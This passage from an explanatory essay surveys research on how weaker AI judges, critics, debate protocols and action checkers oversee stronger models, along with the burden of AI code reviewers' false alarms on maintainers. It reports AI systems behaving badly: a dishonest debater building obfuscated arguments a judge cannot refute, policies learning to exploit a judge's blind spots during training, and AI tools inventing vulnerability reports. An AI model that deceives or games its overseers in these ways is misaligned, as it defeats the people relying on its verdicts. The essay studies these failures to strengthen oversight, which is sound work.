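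A majority vote works poorly when judges approve too readily. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the incorrect comments. A rule that rejected any comment at least four judges objected to caught 30.9% of the incorrect comments and still accepted 95.5% of the correct ones. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, similarly found that taking the lowest score from five inexpensive judges worked better than relying on any one of them.

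Both rules give more weight to objections, which suits judges that rarely object without a reason. But even with the four-vote rule, 14 judges missed 69% of the incorrect comments. The researchers also chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so the rule might do worse on new material.

### Giving the judge a critic

A strong model can also point out possible flaws, so that the weak judge only has to check them. Saunders and colleagues tried this with human judges in 2022. A longer version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

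In debate, two copies of a strong model argue against each other about an answer, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, with AI models as judges. Debate generally led to better verdicts than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed.

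More recent experiments help explain why debate works in some cases and not in others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, had a strong model solve programming problems or logic puzzles. In the consultancy version it then defended its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the model first examined the answer, decided whether to agree and gave its reasons. The researchers scored the judge on right and wrong answers separately and averaged the two scores. They also looked at how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

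| Strong model | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking (consultancy) | Judge did its own checking (debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

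Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judge didn't need to be able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the logic puzzles alone but still benefited from the critic. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

One programming task was to build a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which the branch sizes added up to a given number s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the strong model's program ruled out only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem, found that the program handled them correctly and approved it. The critic pointed out the true minimum and showed that, with three points, the program accepted a total of 3 when the minimum is 5. The judge worked through that case and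 changed its verdict.

The critic had turned a flaw that took some insight to find into a small calculation. A weak judge can catch a deep flaw this way, but the critic has to find it first. The critic is a copy of the policy, and if it has the same blind spot, it will raise no objection for the judge to check.

The judge also has to do the calculation. In another problem, the program gave the wrong result when n was 0, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, included special handling for zero in its table of checks, although the program had none, and confidently rejected the criticism. More argument would probably not have helped, since removing all the replies after the critic's first statement made almost no difference in the pairings where debate worked.

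Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for one of them shrank when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions. They chose tasks whose answers a program could check, so the results may not carry over to research plans or long reports. They also didn't train any models on the verdicts. When developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, training can teach the policy to make the kinds of mistake the judge misses.

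### Occasional failures on easy questions

Surface mistakes become rarer as models improve, but even the strongest models still make some. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each group is based on a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries.

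On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. When they needed at least one correct answer in four tries, all five reached 100%, so they were able to answer every question but didn't always do so.

An evaluator that has only breadth is well suited to catching mistakes of this kind. Because the failures are inconsistent, a second attempt by the same model will often give a different answer. The disagreement shows where to look, though someone still has to find out which answer is right.

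An inexpensive model may be less suited to judging than the easy questions suggest. The least reliable model in Kelly and colleagues' chart was consistently right on only 18.6% of the groups, so it would often disagree with a stronger model that was right. Questions about images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with those than with text. A person who glances at the image may still judge these answers better.

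## Flaws that no single part reveals

Repeating a check can catch an occasional slip, but it can't catch a flaw in how two passages fit together unless at least one attempt compares them.

A document with 200 passages has 19,900 pairs of passages (200 × 199 / 2) and 1,313,400 groups of three (200 × 199 × 198 / 6). An evaluator that reads each passage separately checks all 200 passages but never compares any two of them.

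Showing the model neighbouring passages helps only a little. OpenAIReview shows it eight passages at a time, so passages up to seven apart appear together at some point. In a 200-passage document, that includes 1,372 pairs (6.9%) and about 0.3% of the groups of three. The running summary helps with some of the remaining combinations.

A harness could check every pair, but at the 2% false alarm rate used earlier for single passages, 19,900 comparisons would produce about 400 false alarms. Checking every group of three would produce more than 26,000.

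Some pairs of passages are much more likely to conflict than others, which makes the search easier. One of the planted errors in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) is an abstract that claims a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results report 2.25. A harness that compared every number in the abstract with the results would pair those two passages without trying thousands of other pairs. But it would find only the kinds of conflict its designer expected.

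### Two correct steps and a wrong dose

Suppose the hospitals in the drug trial recorded patients' weights in pounds, and the correct dose is 2 milligrams per kilogram. According to page 12 of the report, the data team divided every weight by 2.2 to convert it to kilograms. The dosing formula on page 40 divides the weight by 2.2 and multiplies the result by 2.

Either conversion from pounds to kilograms would be right without the other. Applying both gives a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms) a calculated weight of 31.8 kilograms, which lowers the dose from 140 milligrams to 64. Even a drug expert has no reason to object after reading only page 40, but anyone who reads both pages together can see the mistake with simple arithmetic.

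Even comparing every pair of pages would miss some flaws. If page 5 gives 206 patients on the drug, page 20 gives 206 on the placebo and page 60 gives 421 in total, any two of those figures could be right, but not all three.

The dropout assumption may be a similar case. The number of patients who left each group could be on one page, their reasons for leaving on another, and their exclusion from the analysis on a third. Catching this flaw takes more than arithmetic, because the evaluator also has to understand why those three facts together would bias the result.

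### Reading the whole document at once

Many models can now take in a whole paper, but they may not compare the right passages. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Search, But Scan*, gave 15 models 1,800 tasks based on 715 scientific papers. Each task was to find an error without being told what to look for. Some errors came from public reviews of rejected papers. An AI model planted the others, often by changing sentences in several sections of a paper.

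The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 30.3 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 22.5. These scores are lower than recall because they also penalise incomplete reasoning, wrong evidence and unrelated complaints. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage, since it had drafted the errors. The researchers tried eight methods of retrieving relevant passages for the model, and none helped significantly. Retrieval works best when the search target is known in advance, which was not the case here.

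Reasoning models did much better than others. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. The same caution applies to *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tested whether models could find plot holes planted in stories. Models did considerably worse as the stories got longer, and letting them reason more didn't solve the problem. The planted errors that *ProReviewer* missed were mostly inconsistent numbers or a confusion of cause and effect.

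*Lost in Stories* (2026) found that long stories written by AI also contradict themselves, especially about facts and the timing of events. The contradictions tended to occur in predictable parts of a story, so an evaluator could check those parts first.

### Omissions, wrong goals and thinly spread errors

Even a perfect comparison of every group of passages would miss some flaws. If a trial report omits the reasons patients dropped out, the omission creates no conflict between passages. To notice it, an evaluator needs a list of what a trial report should contain, or enough knowledge to write one.

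A report can also be complete and consistent but answer the wrong question. Suppose doctors wanted to know whether the drug prevents strokes, but the trial measured only blood pressure. Every page might correctly support the conclusion about blood pressure. To catch the flaw, an evaluator has to compare the report with what the doctors wanted to know, just as someone checking a formal proof has to compare the statement it proves with the one that was intended.

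In other cases, the error is spread thinly over many steps. Suppose an argument depends on 30 independent steps all being right. If each step is 99% likely to be right, the argument has a 74% chance of being right. If each is 96% likely, the chance is only 29%. An evaluator that checks whether each step is reasonable will approve every step in both arguments. A harness can multiply the probabilities, but this helps only if the evaluator can tell 96% from 99%.

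### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

An error confined to one step can be just as hard to catch if the argument is very long and nobody knows which step is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had been testing debates in which people argued about physics questions in front of a human judge. A debater would break a claim into smaller claims, and the debate would continue on one of those until it reached something the judge could settle. They hoped this would let a judge rely on a huge argument after seeing only a small part of it. Instead, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but neither could find the mistake in.

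Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges in two, the honest debater still can't tell which claims are false.

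Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. The debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, then repeats the process many times. If the answer is wrong, many of the smaller claims will probably be false, and the debater can use them to defend almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false, so a very capable policy could produce such an argument without being able to point out its flaw, even if it tried.

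A dishonest argument can look almost identical to an honest one if nearly all its steps are right, so a judge who checks steps at random may not be able to tell them apart. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, 100 random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. But if the conclusion could be false only when at least 5% of the steps were wrong, 100 checks would expose a false conclusion more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a false conclusion requires many flaws.

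With enough computing power, both debaters could write out their whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human could check every step. Checking every step is enough if the full argument is short enough to write down and each step is easy to judge. An argument about the factors of RSA-2048 would be far too long, because it would have to rule out about 10^308 whole numbers.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they saw no easy way to distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

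### Making the author dispute the doubts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, who makes the argument, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and states whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until the last round, which is settled by human judgment. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong, and larger errors count for more.

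Suppose a prover falsely claims that a number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one. It therefore gives each range a 90% chance of containing none, and the original claim no chance of being true. In a simplified version with one round, the prover picks a range and states that 90% is too low. It is right nine times out of ten, gaining 0.1 points each time, and wrong one time out of ten, losing 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, the prover would have to know where the factor is.

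A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover. If the number is prime, the estimator can still give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor and insist that one of them contains a factor. The estimator is completely wrong about the number, but the honest prover wins only 0.1 points for correcting any one range. With a thousand ranges, it would win only 0.001, because the estimator's error is divided among more claims.

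To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims can't change the conclusion much. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small. An argument that fails if any one of ten claims fails has a ρ of 10. They give the example of a more stable argument, which claims that most studies find a drug effective when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

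They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator, as long as it knows the answer to every smaller claim. They also prove that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that does well against it on average, even if the prover's argument is unstable and obfuscated. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This term is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only with a few claims per round.

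The proof shows that such an estimator exists but doesn't give a usable way to build one, because the construction relies on already knowing the true answers. Developers would have to hope training produces one. The result also concerns average rewards, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on every question. And because the protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one, it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical steps, where one mistake can invalidate the whole argument, and debate for less exact claims. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of their main theorem.

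The first attempt to train models this way failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used reading comprehension questions and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main experiment, and the prover often proposed smaller claims that had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. But the models were very small, the debates were short, and no test contained deliberately hidden flaws, so the failure is weak evidence about what stronger models could do.

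*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. The author again breaks a claim into smaller ones, but the critic can reject the argument as too fragile. Otherwise the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, with more important claims more likely to be chosen. The critic has to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't need to know which claims are false.

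Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the author reports that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 reports must be false. Checking ten of them at random would find at least one false report about 96% of the time. If the author had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false report could be enough to overturn the claim, and ten checks would have only a 20% chance of finding it.

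The savings grow when the smaller claims rest on still smaller ones. If each claim rests on 99 others, the third level down has 970,299 claims. If every level is as robust as the one with 66 supporting papers, one random path down has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim, and about 190 paths have a 95% chance of finding one. Unlike the guarantee in prover-estimator debate, this one applies to each question separately. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better.

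This would let a critic with little depth supervise a much more capable author, but only if the final judge can recognise a false claim. If 17 papers are wrong because they all make the dropout assumption, and the judge doesn't notice it, random checks will never expose the error.

### How many actions to check at once

Developers face a similar choice when a model checks an AI agent's planned actions, such as refunds or database changes, before the agent carries them out. Showing the checker several actions at once costs less per action and seems to make it more likely to notice how they interact. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (August 2026), Han, Yan and Zhang tested whether this improves the checker's decisions.

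They took correct plans for a shop's customer service agent and replaced one action with a wrong one that the shop's system would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. Each faulty plan had a correct twin that differed only in that action. The checker saw either the final action alone or the last two, three, five or eight actions, and the error was always in the final one. These are the shares of plans that two of the six models rejected:

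| Actions shown | Llama 3.3 70B, faulty plans | Llama 3.3 70B, correct plans | Claude Opus 4.8, faulty plans | Claude Opus 4.8, correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

Llama rejected nearly every plan when it saw longer sequences, so its results on the faulty plans alone would wrongly suggest that longer sequences made it a better checker. All six models were best at separating faulty plans from correct ones when they saw one or two actions, both in the shop and in a second test environment. The shop had only 31 correct plans, so small differences in its false alarm rates could be due to chance, but the second environment had 200 correct plans.

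Much of the problem arose because the checker didn't have the results of actions the agent had not yet carried out. When the researchers supplied the results for the shop, Llama rejected 78.0% of the faulty eight-action plans and only 29.0% of the correct ones. A real checker couldn't have this information in advance, and having another model predict the results hardly helped with eight actions. In the second environment, supplying the actual results removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms.

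These plans each contained one wrong action, so they couldn't show the main potential benefit of a longer view, which is catching actions that are wrong only in combination. To test for this, Han and colleagues built a separate set of 100 plans, each with a harmless change followed one, two or four steps later by another change. They predicted that detection would rise sharply once the checker could see both changes.

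The test couldn't settle the question, because the second change was harmful by itself in all 100 plans. The three models tested caught every error before they could see the first change, so seeing it couldn't help them catch more. Han and colleagues therefore report their prediction as untested, not refuted. A better test might use two $60 refunds on a $100 order, where either refund is acceptable alone.

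### Bringing distant flaws into one place

With a running summary, a checker can compare each of 200 passages with the summary instead of comparing all 19,900 pairs of passages. If the harness writes the summary, the author does no extra work, but the summary may leave out a fact needed to find a flaw. An author can prevent some of those omissions by keeping a table of every quantity, its unit and its source. But the author has to update the table after every revision, and someone has to check that it matches the text.

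Another method is to state an invariant, a condition that must stay true throughout the work. If the report said at the top of every section that all weights after page 12 are in kilograms, an evaluator could find the second conversion by reading page 40 alone. In a program, the author can attach units to the numbers so that the computer rejects the second conversion. This method takes planning, and every later change has to respect the condition. It also depends on the author having thought about units, since otherwise they would not have written the rule.

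Redundancy makes a flaw visible in more places. If every table gave the number of patients on the drug (206), the number on the placebo (206) and the total (421), any one table would expose the mismatch. For a larger claim, the author might need a second analysis or an independent set of data. That can double the work, and it helps only if the two don't share a mistake. Some true claims have only one line of support, and a protocol that requires redundancy will reject them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also relies on robustness, but it checks a single author without an opposing debater.

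The most demanding option is to write out exactly what each step of an argument depends on. Lean requires this of mathematical proofs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires something similar of a debater, so that a human has to judge only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that whoever writes a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

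An AI author can produce that much text more easily than a person can, so it may be reasonable to ask for it. But Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in any reasonable time. Their confidence may come from experience with many similar cases. A policy that reached its conclusions this way would have to construct a separate argument for the evaluator, and might not be able to find the errors in that argument.

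## False alarms and the reader's attention

Someone has to read any evaluator's reports and decide what to fix. A broad evaluator can produce hundreds of reports overnight, and the people who can judge them are often the same experts who had no time to read the work itself. In the 200-passage example, three passes by the cheap model produce about twelve false alarms and at most one real flaw. If each report takes an expert an hour to check, checking them all takes more than a day and a half of working time.

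### When a finding is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding which findings OpenAI's code reviewer should show. The value of showing one is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The benefit of catching a real flaw is avoiding the harm it would have done. The harm from a false alarm is whatever damage it does beyond the time spent checking it, such as an unnecessary change to the code or a loss of trust in the reviewer.

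Suppose a reviewer suspects a bug that would destroy customer data and take 40 hours to clean up. The suspicion has a 30% chance of being right and takes an hour to check, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. The expected time saved by reporting it is 0.3 × 40 − 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or about 10.7 hours. Now suppose the reviewer is 95% sure of a typing error in a comment. Fixing it would save a later reader two minutes, checking it takes three, and a false alarm wastes ten. The expected time saved is 0.95 × 2 − 3 − 0.05 × 10, or −1.6 minutes. The reviewer should therefore report the bug and not the typing error, despite being much less sure of the bug.

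Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth showing:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Reporting the data bug is worth the reader's time if the probability that it is real is above 1.5 / 40.5, or about 4%. For the typing error the threshold is 13 / 12, which is more than 1, so even a certain finding isn't worth the reader's time.

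The rule also limits how many passes are worthwhile. A third pass over the 200-passage document has a 14.4% chance of catching a flaw that the first two missed. If missing the flaw would waste 40 hours and the other times are the same as for the data bug, the third pass saves an average of 0.144 × 39, or 5.6 hours, after allowing an hour for checking. But it also produces about four false alarms, which take up six hours, so the team should stop after two passes. If missing the flaw would waste 400 hours, seven passes are worthwhile.

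Applying the rule requires a reliable estimate of the chance that a finding is correct, and a guess at the harm. The rule also applies to each finding separately, so a hundred suspicions like the data bug, each with a 5% chance of being right, would all qualify, even though checking them would take 100 hours. A team with 20 hours to spare has to choose which to check, and it may trust the later reports less after finding nothing in the first ten.

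### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision when they deployed the reviewer in 2025. They argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool, and that it catches no problems if nobody uses it. Developers can adjust the balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most critical problems, as many as possible, or something in between.

When GPT-5 received only the diff, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms, because a check in another file may make a line that looks unsafe harmless. With the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. After the model was trained specifically for code review, engineers judged an even smaller share of its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects to be wrong or unimportant.

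OpenAI uses different checkers to train its code-writing models. A training-time checker can be over-sensitive because no person has to read its objections, so the checking effort in the rule is close to zero. It can also have extra information about the task's requirements, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. Still, Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such a checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code. A model also learns nothing from a checker that rejects every valid solution, as some in VerifierBench did.

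By October 2025 the deployed reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The other 47.3% were not all false alarms, because an author may agree with a comment and postpone the work. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive, but only some developers react. OpenAI sells the product, so it has an interest in favorable figures. None of these figures measures how many flaws the reviewer missed.

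The reviewer kept much of its recall on a small computing budget. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. A cheap pass may therefore save computing but take up more of people's time. If it saves $1 and adds one false alarm that takes an engineer paid $100 an hour 15 minutes to dismiss, the team loses $24. Comparisons of cheap and expensive models that count only the computing bill leave out the engineer's time.

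High precision can lead people to trust a reviewer too much. In the talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that people had begun to rely on it to verify code and might assume that code it approved was safe to release. That would be a mistake with any reviewer, and especially with one whose developers chose to let it miss more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### What a list of findings does to a reader

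An AI review can also change what people look at. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, to review small programs containing planted problems. The developers worked alone, started from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), or started from what they believed was an AI review. The researchers had written this last review themselves to include every planted problem, and had ChatGPT reword it. Each condition had 24 reviews:

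| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers with ChatGPT's review reported about four more problems but found no more of the planted ones. On average, two outside developers rated the planted problems most severe and ChatGPT's additional ones least severe. ChatGPT suggested adding comments to code that was already easy to follow, and it missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

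ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers kept most of what it reported. If they had kept all of those problems and found half of the rest, the same share they found when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. That estimate is generous, because the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. Even so, the developers added very little of their own.

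The line counts suggest why. Each developer commented on about as many lines with ChatGPT's review as without it, but different developers chose more of the same lines. In terms of the catch formula, the review raised the chance that developers would examine the flagged lines and lowered it for the rest. It also made them less independent, so a second person who starts from the same review adds less than one who starts without it.

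The developers didn't save time even when the review contained every planted problem, probably because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant. The study was small, the programs had at most 528 lines, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A better reviewer would miss fewer serious flaws, but its list could still draw people's attention away from the ones it missed.

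Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the person has finished their own. That wouldn't save time, but it would keep the two searches separate. Yang and colleagues also cite an industry study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close their pull requests.

### Two floods of reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that several AI scanners have examined, used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities. In 2025 the rewards attracted large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), who founded curl, describes one report in which the function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented.

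According to LWN, the maintainers asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They also banned offenders, but those people could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The maintainers ended the rewards at the start of February 2026.

The invented reports then almost disappeared, but the workload grew. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, describes reports arriving at twice the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% confirmed as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood of AI reports. According to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day by May.

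Accurate reports can take more time than nonsense. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist but has to understand a plausible one, and a real flaw needs a patch, a record of when it appeared and a public advisory. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that assessing a report took the seven-member security team anywhere from hours to several days. In a weekly email of October 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that about ten reports were arriving each day. At only four hours each, they would occupy five people full time. Some are duplicates, because different people run the same tools on the same code.

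The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief at returning to new features, documentation and waiting pull requests. Stenberg expected no serious harm from the pause but acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited.

Later in the year, curl joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs and one to be completely wrong. The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if all bugs count. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability, which lowered the first figure.

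### The argument among Linux developers

Kernel developers also argued about Sashiko's false alarms. Andrew Morton wanted people who submit memory management patches to respond to its comments. Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, which counted any review with at least one valid comment as a hit. Stoakes (2026) replied on the kernel mailing list with an estimate that only about half of the individual comments were valid.

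Stoakes objected mainly to the requirement to answer every comment. A newcomer might keep rewriting a patch to satisfy a false alarm until a maintainer stepped in. Running the tool again often produces new comments, so a patch might never be finished. Some comments are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they matter, which adds work for people who already have too much. Stoakes preferred to let experienced maintainers use Sashiko as they saw fit and consider only serious bugs, if checking them didn't take long.

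Others were happier with Sashiko. In an LWN discussion titled *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026), a kernel developer, wrote that most colleagues considered the number of false alarms acceptable, and that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one recent set of patches. Tso (2026) pointed out on the mailing list that kernel developers had long welcomed reports from Intel's automated testing service because they were useful and contained few false alarms.

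In the same LWN discussion, pm215 (2026) argued that a mistaken human reviewer at least learns something from the correction, whereas a tool's false alarm is "pure loss". pm215 also cited an article by the developers of Coverity, a program that searches code for bugs without running it. They found that users might reject the tool if its first few reports were wrong. They considered a false alarm rate above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. Sashiko would meet that standard if the Linux Foundation's estimate of its false alarm rate is right, but would fall far short of it if Stoakes's is.

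pbonzini replied that a tool that understands more of the code can afford more false alarms, partly because even a wrong comment may show where the code needs explaining. That helps when the code is confusing, but the developer still has to spend time finding out that the comment is wrong.

A convincing false alarm can do harm beyond wasting time. In *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), an exchange between two LWN readers, iabervon worried that developers might introduce new bugs while responding to mistaken comments. Paf had not yet seen Sashiko insist on a wrong fix. But the completely wrong report in Anthropic's email to curl recommended replacing correct code with a version that contained the vulnerability the report warned about.

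### When the real findings run out

Repeated reviews tend to make this balance worse. In early 2026, the developers of UDisks and libblockdev, two Linux storage programs totaling about 100,000 lines of code, had Claude Opus 4.6 review everything several times. Each review stopped after a certain number of problems, and after the developers fixed those, the next review produced a new list. The reviews led to more than 200 fixes. The largest group dealt with failures to release resources such as memory, mostly in error-handling code.

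As the catch formula predicts, the last run found almost no new real problems, and false alarms and trivial complaints outnumbered them. Reviews restricted to one module or file found slightly more problems there but also produced more false alarms, because the model couldn't see how the rest of the program used the code.

A list with nothing new in it didn't prove that the code was sound, and changing the question was more useful than repeating it. The developers tested the model on two known vulnerabilities, where UDisks failed to check whether a user was allowed to back up or restore the header of an encrypted disk. Two general reviews missed both, as had two experienced developers, but a third review with instructions to concentrate on security found them. The model also didn't review the programs' tests until the developers asked it to, and then it found many problems in them.

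The low-prevalence effect may also make the person reading the reports worse at spotting the real ones. No study described here measured this in triage, but a maintainer who has dismissed thirty reports in a row may well dismiss the thirty-first too quickly.

### What each remedy discards

Ranking puts the findings most worth checking first. Under OpenAI's rule, a 5% chance of losing customer data should rank well above a definite typo, so ranking by confidence alone would put them in the wrong order. But including severity in the ranking relies on the evaluator's judgment of harm. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that AI tools are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, though human reporters are too.

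Reporters usually exaggerate problems, and Stenberg thinks they almost never understate one, so a severe flaw is more likely to get lost among inflated reports than to be ranked at the bottom. Ranking mainly discards minor flaws, along with any severe flaw that looks minor to someone who doesn't know how people use the work. curl can't drop its minor vulnerabilities, because another body in the international system for numbering vulnerabilities could register them anyway. Since late October, its maintainers have handled minor vulnerabilities in public, where others can help, and kept only the severe ones private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time.

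A second model can filter the findings before a person sees them. Such filters have removed many false alarms, including some on code that developers had already repaired, but they also discard real flaws that the second model can't follow. If the filter has less depth than the original evaluator, the real flaws it discards will tend to be the subtlest. If the same model does both jobs, it may repeat its original misreading and approve the false alarm.

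Even the person who wrote the code can filter reports poorly. Trębacz at first thought several of the reviewer's comments were wrong, and needed an hour of close study to see that one of them was right. A filter that spends a minute on each report would probably have discarded that comment.

Running the program to demonstrate a flaw eliminates nearly all invented ones. Anthropic's scanner supplied code to reproduce its findings, and 41 of 45 were real problems. But a demonstration doesn't show that a problem matters. Stenberg complains that AI tools now combine curl's options in ways that no real user is likely to, then report the result as a vulnerability. If an application did use such a combination, its developers would often notice the fault immediately.

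Requiring a demonstration also discards real flaws that are hard to trigger or produce no visible failure, such as the missing permission checks in UDisks. Most flaws in a drug trial report are even harder to demonstrate, because there is nothing to run.

A cap limits how much anyone has to read, but it discards everything below the cut-off, whether true or false. It works best when there are few flaws to find and the findings are ranked well. In CRBugBench, a cap of one finding instead of five would have lowered the best agent's recall by about 30 percentage points. A cap also does more damage when the evaluator is thorough. The limit of five criticisms in the study of *Nature* papers, for example, seems to have discarded mostly good ones.

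curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, which limits proposed fixes but not vulnerability reports. Its July pause was the strictest cap possible on reports. For almost three years, every vulnerability that curl published had been of low or medium severity, so a month without reports seemed a small risk. Then, in the autumn, the maintainers received a report of a high-severity flaw, which Anthropic had found, according to Stenberg's weekly email of November 14, 2026. If that report had arrived in July, it would have waited until August.
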